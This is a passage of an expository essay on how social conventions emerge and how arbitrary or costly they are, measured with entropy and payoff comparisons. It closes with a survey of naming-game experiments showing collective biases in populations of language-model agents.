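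Signals helped even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation is not an equilibrium. With six signals, a group could spend most of its time cooperating, although cooperation repeatedly breaks down and has to restart. Under the payoffs from the first section, a few agents who use a handshake in a population of defectors earn 3 with one another and 2 with everyone else. The defectors earn 2, so the handshakers spread. Then an agent appears that gives the handshake and defects. It earns 4 from each handshaker, more than the 3 they earn from one another, so agents like it take over. A new group with a different signal can then start the process again. A false handshake has no such advantage in the Stag Hunt, where it would have earned 3 while an honest one earned 4.

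*Observations on Cooperation* (2020) describes a similar cycle in which checking the handshake slightly lowers an agent's payoff. Handshakers who cooperate replace plain defectors, and handshakers who defect then replace those cooperators. Plain defectors return because they avoid the loss from checking. The amount of cooperation in a group depends on how long each stage lasts.

The Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma still differ when signals are costly. In the models of *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), costly signals led to almost complete cooperation in the Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators survived alongside defectors but did not take over, and they could still be exploited. A larger reward for mutual cooperation helped cooperators, but exploiters became more common when successful strategies spread too quickly.

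## How arbitrary a norm is and whom it costs

When a population plays the stag hunt, chance can determine both which signal the agents use and whether they hunt stag at all, but only whether they hunt stag affects payoffs. We therefore need separate measures of how easily a pattern could have been different and who would have gained or lost if it had been.

### Degrees of arbitrariness

Lewis's definition divides patterns into conventions and everything else. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that it puts very different cases in the same class. Suppose two agents get 1 each if both choose A, 100 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Both matches can meet Lewis's conditions, so a group that settles on B has a convention. But the group was very unlikely to settle on A, and the obvious explanation for B is that it gives each agent a hundred times as much. Lewis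 answered that a sufficiently poor alternative does not count, because the members could not come to know that everyone would follow it. A would be a perfectly good alternative if B also gave 1, so this answer requires a cut-off somewhere between 1 and 100 at which A stops being one. O'Connor thinks it clearer to say that conventions can be more or less arbitrary.

How arbitrary a norm is depends on the number of alternatives as well as their quality. If a country had to develop its traffic rules again from nothing, it would have about an even chance of ending up driving on the same side of the road, but English speakers inventing a word for a fork would almost certainly not arrive at "fork" again.

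O'Connor's measure comes from information theory, in which an outcome carries more information the more surprising it is. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits. That is 0 bits for a certainty, 1 bit for an even chance and 3 bits for a chance of one in eight. The average over all possible outcomes is the *entropy*:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

O'Connor measures how arbitrary an outcome is by applying the entropy formula to the equilibria that a population might reach. The harder it is to predict which equilibrium will evolve, the higher the entropy. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits because its result is easy to predict.

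Basins of attraction can supply the probabilities. In a game where matching on A pays 1 and matching on B pays x, let a be the share of the population that chooses A. An agent who chooses A earns a on average, and one who chooses B earns x(1 − a). A therefore spreads only if a is greater than x/(1 + x), which leaves it a basin, and so a probability, of 1/(1 + x). For x = 4, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, and

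H = −(0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8) = 0.46 + 0.26 = 0.72 bits.

| Payoff x for matching on B | Probability of ending at A | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 1/51 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1/101 | 0.08 |

Gilbert's case, in the last row, is about as predictable as the coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. Entropy is 0 only when one outcome is certain, so almost every pattern is at least slightly conventional on this measure. Entropy has no upper limit, because n equally likely outcomes give log₂ n bits. The signalling game with two equally likely states scores 1 bit, and a group choosing its name from ten equally likely letters would score 3.3 bits.

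O'Connor also applies the measure to records of human societies. Languages can order subject, verb and object in six ways, which would give an entropy of 2.59 bits if all six were equally common. In a sample of 402 languages, 45 per cent use subject-object-verb and 42 per cent use subject-verb-object, as English does. The actual entropy is 1.57 bits, about the same as for three equally likely options. One proposed explanation is that the common orders spread information more evenly through a sentence. If so, a language's word order depends partly on usefulness and partly on chance.

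Her other data record which tasks men and women did in 185 societies. Only men hunted large aquatic animals, so that task scores 0. Spinning, mostly women's work, scores 0.52. Leatherwork scores 0.99, because about as many societies gave it to men as to women. These scores measure how predictable each division of labour was, but not whether either sex would have preferred a different one.

### Likelihood, payoff and stability

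Probability is only one of the things that can make a convention seem less arbitrary. In *Natural Conventions and Indirect Speech Acts*, Simons and Zollman (2019) call a convention more *natural* if it has a higher payoff, is more likely to emerge, or is harder to dislodge once it exists. In the game where B yields 50, B is more natural than A on all three scales. It has the higher payoff, about 98 per cent of starting points lead to it, and a population at A would abandon A if just over 2 per cent of its members switched to B.

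The scales can also rank conventions differently. In the Stag Hunt, the convention with the higher payoff is the less natural one on the other two scales. Stag hunting yields a payoff of 4 and hare hunting 3, but only a quarter of starting points lead to stag hunting. Stag hunting is also easier to dislodge, because it collapses if more than a quarter of the population switches to hare, whereas hare hunting survives until more than three quarters switch to stag.

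Sometimes an option is more likely simply because it stands out. People who must meet a stranger in New York without communicating often choose Grand Central Station at noon, although any other agreed place and time would do as well. Gasparri (2023), in *Inherent and probabilistic naturalness*, objects to treating this likelihood as the same kind of property as a good payoff or resistance to change, which belong to the pattern of behaviour itself. Likelihood belongs to the event of a population adopting the pattern, though the pattern's own properties can help cause that event. Gasparri therefore separates *inherent* naturalness from *probabilistic* naturalness. O'Connor's entropy measures only the probabilistic kind, at least when its inputs are basins of attraction.

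For the same reason, a convention with high entropy can still be hard to change. The driving game scores a full bit because either side could have won at the start, but once everyone drives on the left, more than half would have to switch together before the rest had reason to follow. O'Connor notes that the measure can reflect stability in models where agents keep experimenting. In those models, the probabilities can be the shares of time a population spends at each equilibrium.

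Ownership is a harder case. Skyrms describes a contest over a resource in which each agent either fights or yields. If both fight, they get nothing. If only one fights, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both yield, they get 2 each. Without a rule, a population moves towards two thirds fighters and one third yielders, who all average 1.33. If everyone fights when they already hold the resource and yields when they don't, owners get 4 and intruders 1, an average of 2.5. The opposite rule, under which intruders fight and owners yield, gives the same average. On these numbers, favouring owners looks as arbitrary as driving on a particular side of the road, but human societies seem to favour owners far more often than intruders.

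Smead and Forber (2022), in *Convention and the Origins of Ownership*, distinguish how prevalent a norm is from how conventional it is. They discuss models in which the network of contacts between agents changes over time. When the resource is worth little, ownership is conventional but seldom evolves, and norms against ownership tend to evolve instead. Ownership predominates when the resource is worth a lot, but it is then no longer conventional. They suggest that a conventional norm of ownership can have a non-conventional origin. If so, the chance that a norm would emerge under the original conditions may be a poor guide to how many alternatives the group has now.

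### How the model affects the measure

The main objection to the entropy measure is that its value depends on how the modeller describes the situation. O'Connor's example is two friends who watch one of two favourite films each week. If each film is equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. Adding a 2 per cent chance that they sit and talk instead, with the two films sharing the rest equally, raises the entropy to 1.12 bits, though the friends behave as before. A modeller could raise it further by adding more unlikely options.

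How finely a model divides outcomes can greatly change how arbitrary a norm looks. Suppose that pricing programs always end up well above the competitive price, at any of ten levels with equal probability. If each level counts as a separate outcome, the entropy is 3.3 bits and the result looks highly arbitrary. If the model records only "high" or "competitive", the entropy is 0. Both figures are correct, because the first measures uncertainty about the exact price and the second measures uncertainty about whether customers pay too much.

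Real data have the same problem. Researchers still have to decide which outcomes count as the same, and many languages share a word order because they are related or have influenced one another. O'Connor replies that no description is right for every purpose, so the description should fit the question. Asking how tasks would be divided between the sexes without other constraints requires a simplified model, while asking how they are divided in societies that farm with ploughs requires records of those societies. Researchers still have some freedom in choosing a description, but she thinks it is too little to prevent useful comparisons.

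This answer seems reasonable as long as anyone who reports an entropy also lists the outcomes it covers. Without that list, "highly arbitrary" could describe a choice among ten harmless letters or ten ways of overcharging.

### Swapping labels

A norm is substantive if another available equilibrium would leave someone clearly better or worse off. The choice between such equilibria has ethical content in the sense that someone has a stake in it. Entropy does not measure this stake, as two very similar games show.

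In the signalling game with two states, swapping red and green in every agent's strategy turns one signalling system into the other, and every agent still earns 1.

Suppose agents carry blue or yellow tags and divide a resource in pairs. Whenever a blue agent meets a yellow one, the blue agent demands two thirds and the yellow agent one third. Neither can gain by changing its demand alone, because a larger demand would leave it with nothing and a smaller one would waste part of the resource. Swapping blue and yellow in every agent's strategy produces another equilibrium, but it doubles every yellow agent's share in these meetings and halves every blue agent's.

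If these mirror-image equilibria are the only possible outcomes and are equally likely, both games have an entropy of exactly 1 bit. In each game, the swap leaves the total payoff unchanged and, if the two groups are equally large, also leaves the list of payoffs from highest to lowest unchanged. The games differ only when payoffs are compared agent by agent. Agents can switch signals, but a tag stays with its bearer, so the same agents lose in every round. If chance reassigned the tags before each meeting, everyone would average one half in the long run and the swap would matter much less.

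Swapping labels misses some of the losses a norm causes. Exchanging the names of two colluding sellers leaves the price just as high, and exchanging two hare hunters leaves both with hare. Finding these losses requires comparing the norm with a different kind of equilibrium, such as competitive pricing or stag hunting.

The comparison also depends on which equilibria count as available. It is sensible to count only those that a population could reach and remain in. This excludes the equilibrium of the driving game in which everyone tosses a coin before each encounter, because it is unstable. If it counted, driving on the left would be substantive, since tossing coins would leave everyone worse off. In a signalling game with three states, it doesn't matter which of the six complete codes a group uses. Having a complete code is still substantive, because partial pooling is a stable alternative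 in which agents succeed only two thirds of the time.

As this example shows, the definition covers beneficial norms as well as harmful ones. An equal split between blue and yellow agents is also substantive, even though it is fair, because the blue agents would do better under the convention that favours them. A norm costs someone, in this sense, if an available alternative would leave them clearly better off. This is a reason to examine the norm more closely, but not in itself an objection to it.

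### Counting the customers

Lewis's fourth condition requires each member to prefer that nobody depart from the pattern. Whether a pattern meets this condition depends on who counts as a member, as collusion shows.

Suppose two sellers can each supply a product at a cost of 4. A hundred customers are each willing to pay up to 10 and buy from whichever seller is cheaper. Both sellers charge 9, and each holds to that price because a cut would set off a price war. They share the customers equally and earn 250 each per round. If one seller charges 8 instead, it sells to all hundred customers and earns 400 in that round, while the other earns nothing.

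The seller who kept to 9 would certainly have preferred the other to do the same, so if we consider only the sellers, this breach gives no reason to deny that the arrangement is a convention. But each customer saves 1 when a seller departs from it, and would save more in a price war. If the customers count as members, the condition fails for 100 of the 102 people. The third condition, that everyone has roughly the same preferences, also fails, because the sellers gain from a higher price and the customers lose.

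By contrast, adding passengers and pedestrians to the driving game changes nothing, because they too prefer every driver to keep to the same side. So a useful check is to add everyone the norm affects to the game, then ask whether any of them would welcome a breach. The customers of colluding sellers are *outsiders*, people affected by a norm who had no part in settling it.

The check detects conflicts of interest, not all of which are injustices. A rule against burglary would fail it if burglars' interests counted, and Sugden's rule of ownership fails it even when there are no outsiders. A norm can also pass the check while harming everyone equally.

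### Shared losses and fair lotteries

If a population matches on an option that gives each agent 1 when another would give 4, each member loses 3 in every encounter. Nobody benefits from the loss, but nobody would welcome a breach either, because an agent that switched alone would get nothing. The pattern can satisfy all of Lewis's conditions for a convention. It is substantive, but it doesn't set members against each other, because everyone would gain from a change. If just over a fifth of the population switched together, the rest would have reason to follow. Under a convention that favours one tag, by contrast, blue agents who get two thirds would have reason to resist any change.

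A shared loss can also be very hard to avoid. Suppose agents play the Stag Hunt in random groups of ten, and a stag hunter gets 4 if the other nine also hunt stag and nothing otherwise. If a share s of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter earns 4s⁹ on average, which exceeds the 3 from hunting hare only if s is above 96.9 per cent. Nearly every starting point therefore leads to hare, and the entropy is only 0.2 bits. Hunting hare is scarcely arbitrary here, yet every hunter earns one point less than if everyone hunted stag.

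The Prisoner's Dilemma shows a gap in the definition. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so it scores 0 bits, and it isn't substantive either, because there is no other equilibrium to compare it with. Yet both players would do better if both cooperated. A designer who can introduce sanctions or change the payoffs can create equilibria that the agents could not reach by themselves, so the designer's list of alternatives should include those equilibria too.

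Other norms give everyone the same expected payoff but leave some people with less once the outcome is settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two friends, A and B, who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. At Luigi's, A gets 2 and B gets 1. At Fabio's, the payoffs are reversed, and if they go to different places, neither gets anything. If they randomise separately, the equilibrium gives each an average of ⅔, because they often miss each other. If they both follow the same coin toss, they always meet and each can expect 1½, although on any one toss one gets 2 and the other gets 1.

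If the friends toss the coin only once and always return to the winning restaurant, each still expects 1½ per dinner before the toss. But after a hundred dinners, one has 200 and the other 100. If they toss before every dinner, both are likely to end up close to 150. The total is 300 either way, so the single toss creates inequality without increasing the total.

A convention that was equally likely to favour blue or yellow resembles a single coin toss. Neither group had an advantage at the start, which is some defence of it, but the agents did not agree to a lottery, and the losers get less in every round. The defence is weak if equal division is also an available equilibrium, because the agents could then have equal chances and equal results without reducing the total. The same reasoning applies to ownership. Agents that are owners half the time all average 2.5, whereas one that always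 arrives first gets 4 and one that always arrives second gets 1.

### How a neutral rule acquires moral force

A country can drive on the left without making anyone worse off, but a driver who keeps to the right there endangers other people. The choice between two equilibria can therefore be neutral even when breaching the existing one is seriously wrong. We judge the rule by comparing whole patterns of behaviour, and a breach by comparing the existing pattern with what happens when one agent departs from it.

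David Hume described the transition in the eighteenth century. He observed that two men rowing a boat pull together without having promised to, and argued that rules about property develop in a similar way. In a passage that Skyrms quotes, he wrote that the rule of stable possession "acquires force by a slow progression" as people repeatedly experience the inconvenience of breaking it. Lewis also argued that conventions tend to become norms. Once a convention exists, each member can see that the others expect and prefer conformity, and conforming also serves the member's own preferences. Someone who breaks the convention acts against their own preferences and those of the others, who are likely to respond with reproach, distrust or punishment.

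Gilbert accepted that this may often happen but denied that it explains what a convention is. Rational agents could follow one of Lewis's conventions without regarding it as a norm or enforcing it. She instead defined a convention as a principle that a group has jointly accepted. A group of friends could then have a convention of sending thank-you notes even if few of them still did so.

Purely personal habits support the view that moral force is something added to a convention. *Convention for One* describes a doctoral student who happens to try the programming language Python first and then keeps using it. The choice was arbitrary and is hard to reverse, but switching would wrong nobody, because nobody else relies on what the student uses.

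Sugden (2005), in *Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, gives two conditions under which a rule is likely to acquire moral force:

1. Everyone, or almost everyone, in the relevant community follows the rule.
2. Anyone who follows the rule has an interest in the people they deal with following it too.

A third condition for a convention is that following it is in each person's interest as long as the people they deal with follow it too.

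Driving on the left clearly meets these conditions. Ownership meets the second if opponents who break the convention are likely to do so by being aggressive, because somebody who respects other people's possessions loses when others seize theirs. An opponent who always gave way would be even better for that person than one who followed the convention, but people are unlikely to resent that kind of breach.

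Collusion can also meet the conditions, if the relevant community is the sellers. Each seller who keeps the price high loses when a rival undercuts it, so the sellers may come to see a price cut as a betrayal, even though it benefits every customer. The convention that favours blue agents meets the second condition only for the blue agents. A blue agent that demands two thirds gets nothing if the yellow agent demands more than one third, whereas a yellow agent that demands one third gets it whether the blue agent demands one third, a half or two thirds. Blue agents therefore have much more reason to condemn a breach. Yellow agents have an interest in the rule only if it protects them from still larger demands.

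Sugden's conditions thus predict when a group will treat breaking a rule as wrong, which it may do even when the rule harms outsiders or some of its own members. Verbeek (2010), in *Conventions, Norms and Law*, gives emotions a large part in this process. On this account, conventions give people reasons to act because they have come to depend on one another's behaviour, and social norms are conventions backed by dispositions such as resentment and indignation. According to Verbeek (2008), most philosophers who explain moral rules as conventions apply the approach to what Hume called justice and leave aside much of the rest of morality.

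### The distinction between moral and conventional rules

Psychologists have studied how people classify rules. In the 1970s Elliot Turiel set out to show that young children do not see all wrongdoing as just what adults punish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes how a researcher tells a child a short story in which, for example, one pupil pushes another off a swing or wears pyjamas to school. The child says whether the act is wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it or if it happened in another place or at another time, and why.

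Most children answered these questions differently for the two kinds of act by age four, and often earlier. They thought pushing would be wrong anywhere, whatever the teacher said, because it hurts someone. They thought wearing pyjamas was wrong only where a rule forbade it, and as their reason they cited the rule or what people expect. Turiel concluded that moral rules concern harm, justice and rights, while conventional rules help people coordinate.

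Richard Shweder and colleagues doubted that this division holds everywhere. They compared Hindus living around a temple in Bhubaneswar, India, with Americans in Chicago. The Indian participants considered it a grave moral offence for a son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel and colleagues answered that the two groups disagreed about the facts. The Indian participants believed that the son's meal would deny salvation to his father's soul, so to them it was a serious harm.

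Jonathan Haidt asked participants whether anyone was hurt in stories such as one about a family that eats its dog after a car has killed it. Participants in Recife, Brazil, were more likely than those in Philadelphia to treat such acts as moral offences, and social class made a larger difference than city. But Haidt tested for this by asking whether the person should be punished, which is a poor way to separate moral from conventional offences because people punish both.

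Other critics questioned whether the answers belong together. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) replaced playground incidents with more serious adult ones and found that the usual pattern often did not hold. Shaun Nichols found that people condemned a dinner guest for spitting in his own water glass even if the hosts allowed it, which he attributed to disgust. But when Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71 per cent of participants thought the act affected others at the table, and these participants were more likely to condemn it despite the hosts' permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both the cross-cultural question and the status of the "moral" pattern as unresolved.

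Driving on the wrong side of the road shows why the moral-conventional distinction is a poor guide to whom a norm makes worse off. It is wrong only where the rule requires the other side, and a government could change the rule, so two of Turiel's questions classify it as conventional. But it is wrong because it may kill someone, which is a moral reason in his scheme. Royzman and colleagues make the related point that breaking a convention can cause real harm, but the harm depends on an existing rule that may be arbitrary and open to change. Sugden, in *Is there a distinction between morality and convention?*, notes that Hume's approach seems to conflict with the psychologists' claim, since it traces justice to conventional solutions to conflicts of interest. The conflict is smaller if "conventional" describes how a rule arose and "moral" describes what depends on it, because one rule can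 then be both.

### From payoffs to judgements

Turiel's test is meant to separate moral judgements from other kinds, and a judgement can be moral without being correct. Skyrms admits that evolutionary models have a similar limit. He asks whether an evolutionary theory of the social contract shows what people ought to do, and answers "No it does not." He adds that traditional theories, which ask what contract rational people would accept, don't show this either. Each theorist claims to find the one reasonable contract, but even two colleagues may arrive at different ones.

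An outcome whose basin covers 98 per cent of starting points is likely, but its likelihood does not justify it. Comparing payoffs shows who gains and who loses, but somebody still has to decide which losses count. When a convention that favours blue agents is replaced by an equal split, each blue agent loses a sixth of the resource and each yellow agent gains a sixth. Because the gain and the loss are equal, the case for the equal split has to rest on a principle of fairness from outside the game. A program's lower score is also a loss to a person if it stands for that person's money, time or access to something.

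The following table sorts examples by how easily the pattern could have been different (rows) and whether anyone would clearly gain from an available alternative (columns).

| | Nobody would clearly gain | Someone would clearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Could easily have been otherwise** | Which letter a group uses as a name; whether red stands for state 1 or state 2 | Which of two tags gets two thirds of a resource |
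| **Could hardly have been otherwise** | Matching on an option that pays 50 when the other pays 1 | Hunting hare when a stag hunt needs all ten hunters; high prices among sellers that almost always learn to collude |

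## Naming experiments with language models

In experiments where a group of language model agents settles on one letter as a name, the choice leaves no agent worse off. But the outcome is often predictable, because groups running the same model tend to settle on the same letter across runs, even when a single agent shows no preference for it.

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a *naming game* of this kind with groups of 24 copies of one language model. At every step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a pool of ten without seeing the other's choice. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not.

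Before choosing a letter, an agent read a prompt that listed its last five meetings, with the letters both players had chosen and the points the agent had received. The prompt instructed the agent to maximise its own total, given how the other player behaved. It described 100 rounds against a single "Player 2" and never mentioned a group, so the agents had no reason to aim for group-wide agreement. The program shuffled the list of letters each time so that the order would not favour any one letter.

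Agents choosing at random would match one time in ten and lose 35 points per meeting on average. In groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one letter had become dominant by population round 15 (a unit that scales the number of meetings with the size of the group). Llama 2, the oldest of the four models, took longer. Groups of 200 also settled on one letter, in about the same number of population rounds.

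If all ten letters were equally good, each should have won about a tenth of the time, but each model's groups favoured particular letters. When the pool contained the whole alphabet, Llama 3 groups settled on A for the obvious reason that single agents overwhelmingly preferred it from the start. But Llama 2 and Claude groups also had favourites among the ten letters, which did not include A, even though individual agents with empty memories showed no significant preference among them.

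To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the pool to two letters, Q and M. Here are the first choices of agents with empty memories, and the results of 40 runs with each model:

| Model | First choices of M | Runs that ended on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

None of the first choices differs significantly from an even split. The evidence for a *collective bias*, a preference that appears only when agents interact, is overwhelming for the three Llama models. It is weaker for Claude, since a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time. The bias also depends on the letters used. With F and J in place of Q and M, Llama 3 groups chose F in only 24 of 40 runs, a split that could easily be due to chance.

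### From an even split to consensus

The researchers followed the bias in Llama 3.1 from one meeting to the next. After a match in its first meeting, an agent repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and after a mismatch it switched to its partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time. These two habits alone cannot favour either letter, because when an agent that said Q meets one that said M, both switch, which still leaves one Q and one M. At the second meeting M's share was 48.7 per cent, still close to even.

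The asymmetry appeared at the third meeting, when agents had two results to consider. Agents that had said M to a partner who said Q, then Q to a partner who said M, chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. Those that had failed first with Q and then with M chose Q only 45.1 per cent of the time. Agents also abandoned Q more often than M. After a match on Q and then a mismatch, 93.6 per cent switched to M, compared with 84.1 per cent who switched to Q after a match on M and then a mismatch. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, M's share rose to 56.3 per cent.

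A small lead can then grow into a consensus. An agent now meets M more often than Q, so more of its successes are with M, and M makes up more of its record of recent meetings. Suppose, as a simplification, that each agent picks the letter most of its last five partners used, and that its whole memory turns over between steps. M's share then grows from 56 per cent to 62, 71, 85 and 97 per cent. Without the asymmetry, a group could still reach agreement because chance would soon put one letter ahead, but each letter would win about half the time.

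Nobody knows why Llama 3.1 responds differently to the two histories. Collective bias can arise without the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training had almost no initial preference between two random strings of characters, but by the second meeting it chose one of them 63 per cent of the time. A developer who tests one agent at a time, with no history, would therefore miss the bias. Collective bias also persisted with two rewritten versions of the prompt.

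### Agents that refuse to adapt

A *committed minority*, a set of agents that always use another word, may overturn a convention even when no ordinary agent has reason to leave it. Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful coordination on one of two letters, then introduced agents that always used the other.

In Llama 2 groups of 24, overturning M took 16 committed agents, a majority of 67 per cent, while overturning Q took 11. In Claude groups of 24, 5 agents (21 per cent) were enough to overturn either convention. This is consistent with how weak the evidence is that Claude favours M. Llama 3 groups of 48, with a memory of three meetings, needed 6 agents to overturn M but only one to overturn Q. In a laboratory experiment with people, the tipping point was 25 per cent.

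In Llama 3.1 groups, 10 committed agents out of 24 could overturn agreement on M, while agreement on Q collapsed without any committed agents. The group drifted to M even when every agent remembered only successful matches on Q. Agreement on Q is a Nash equilibrium under the payoffs, because an agent that switches alone loses 150 points per meeting, but these agents switched anyway. A particular model can therefore fail to maintain an equilibrium that the payoffs support.

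### The end of chance in large groups

Running a language model for every choice is too slow for groups of many thousands of agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, instead recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, and then simulated agents that drew their choices from these probabilities. This was feasible because an agent with two words and a memory of five meetings can have only 1,365 different histories.

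The experiments used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, QwQ-32B and Phi-4 with eleven word pairs common in tests for stereotypes. Interaction in groups of 24 could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. For example, single Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but their groups mostly settled on "gay". Single agents of all four models had nearly identical tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but QwQ and Phi groups converged on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups converged on "his".

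Larger groups settled on the favoured word more often. For GPT-4o with "White" and "African", the share of runs ending on "African" was 63, 72, 98 and 100 per cent at four increasing group sizes. Above a threshold size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. The threshold was as low as 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". O'Connor's entropy for the choice falls to zero at the threshold.

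Luck matters less in a large group because individual accidents average out. If each agent's first choice is a coin toss, the share choosing a given word typically differs from half by about 10 percentage points in a group of 24, but by only half a percentage point in a group of 10,000. Chance variation can therefore hide a weak but steady pull towards one word in the small group, while the same pull will easily outweigh chance in the large one.

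Flint and colleagues also wrote down an equation for an infinitely large group. If xₖ is the share of agents with history k, and Pₖ(i,j) is the probability that an agent with history i has history k after meeting one with history j, then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i,j).

The first term counts the agents that leave history k, and the second counts those that arrive at it. Consensus on either word is an equilibrium. For most combinations of model and words, either only consensus on the favoured word is stable, or both are stable but a group with empty memories starts in the favoured word's basin of attraction.

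These two cases differ in how conventional the result is. If both words are stable, a group would keep the other word once it was established, so an alternative exists even though new groups never reach it. If only one word is stable, groups using that model have no alternative they could maintain. In either case, a developer could still get a different word by using another model, so the accident that matters is the choice of model rather than what happens in the group's early meetings.

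Groups do not always agree on a word. Large Llama groups never settled on either word in two of the eleven pairs ("old"/"young" and "less"/"more"), although small groups did.

Group size has a related effect on opinions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how likely agents were to adopt an opinion given how many others held it, in groups of 20 to 500. As groups grew, the majority's influence stayed the same or strengthened slightly, while the models' built-in bias tended to weaken, so the group's existing opinion mattered more relative to that bias.

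### Who meets whom

In all the naming games so far, any agent could meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the choice records from the earlier work to simulate 1,000 to 100,000 agents on networks. The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, agents chose between "she" and "he". When any agent could meet any other, "she" won 95 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run in larger groups. When each agent had only four fixed contacts, "he" won 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. The reversal became more reliable as the groups grew, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

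Sparse networks usually slowed agreement, by a factor of up to twelve for QwQ. But they also let Llama groups agree on "old" or "young", which freely mixing groups of the same size never did. This worked only if agents kept the same neighbours. When the researchers reshuffled contacts before every meeting, the groups again failed to agree.

The position of committed agents mattered more. On the most uneven network, about half of the agents had four or five contacts, while a few had dozens. The median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 per cent if they occupied the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if they were placed at random and 35 per cent if they had the fewest contacts. An estimate that assumes free mixing can therefore overstate the share needed to overturn a convention.

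How much agents remember also affects the result. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran 432 games with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using ten letters and networks of 16 agents with three contacts each. In loosely clustered networks, extending memory from two meetings to ten raised the time to settle from 419 meetings to 615. In tightly clustered networks it cut the time from 926 to 190, but the groups that settled quickly were more divided, because neighbours agreed while different clusters kept different letters. Pairs can therefore match about 90 per cent of the time in a group with no common convention.

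### Tipping a group in stages

How strongly a convention resists change also depends on the alternative. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the share of committed agents needed for every possible switch among eight words for emotions. In groups of agents running a DeepSeek model, a committed 3 per cent could move the group from one word to another, while the reverse switch took 63 per cent. For another pair, the group switched in one direction without any committed agents, but no number of them could move it in the other direction.

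Such asymmetries sometimes make an indirect switch easier than a direct one. If switching directly from A to B needs a committed majority, a smaller group may establish C first and then move everyone from C to B. These routes are uncommon. For fewer than 10 per cent of the routes with one intermediate word, the committed shares needed for the two stages added up to less than the share needed for the direct switch.

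A committed minority can sometimes overturn a convention by first promoting an intermediate word, even if that word never becomes the convention. In one simulation of a Qwen model with three words available, a minority that promoted only its target word needed 17 per cent of the agents to succeed. A minority of 14 per cent succeeded by first promoting a third word, which weakened the existing convention, and then switching to its target. If it switched too late, the third word took over. A designer who knows only how large a direct challenge the group can withstand may therefore overestimate the convention's stability.

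### Do payoffs drive these agents?

The agents in these games had instructions to maximise their points, and their behaviour looks as if they obeyed. But a naming game is a poor test of that. If an agent expects its partner to choose a letter with probability b, choosing that letter earns on average

100b − 50(1 − b) = 150b − 50.

Under any payoffs that reward a match, including these, the best letter is always the one with the highest b. An agent that ignores the points and copies its partners' most frequent choice will therefore act exactly like one that maximises its points.

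Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared their agents' choices with two simple rules. Under the first, an agent responds to its partners' recent choices. Under the second, it repeats whatever has earned it the most. The first rule fitted better at every memory length, which is compatible with both sensible maximising and plain copying. Maximising cannot explain why, as Ashery and colleagues noticed, some agents accepted a loss to reduce their partner's score, as if the partner were an opponent.

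Agents can agree on a word even when they earn no points for agreeing. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, gave each agent a list of words and no payoff. A speaker proposed a word from its list, and the listener was prompted to decide whether to add it. If the listener said yes, both agents discarded all their other words. If it said no, it kept its list but still added the word if it was new. Groups of up to 150 agents converged on one word out of thousands, though some runs with one model had not converged when the simulation stopped.

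Two probabilities summarise a listener in this game. Let π be the chance that it says yes to a word it already has, and φ the chance that it says yes to a new one. Suppose that only words A and B remain and φ is zero. When an agent with only A speaks to one with both words, the listener drops B with probability π. When the agent with both words speaks, half the time it says A, and then drops B with probability π. The other half of the time it says B, and its partner is no longer committed to A. Over the two directions, A gains π + π/2 committed agents and loses ½, so a majority grows only if π exceeds ⅓. With mistaken acceptances included, the condition becomes

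3π − 2φ − 1 > 0.

If φ is 0.5, for example, π must exceed ⅔. The models differed greatly on these measures. Mistral 7B recognised its own words almost perfectly and rarely accepted new ones. Llama 3.1 8B accepted many new words at a high *temperature* (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Phi-3 often rejected words it already had. At the highest temperature, its π was about 0.30, slightly below the threshold. Its groups still reached agreement, perhaps because the threshold is exact only for infinitely large groups.

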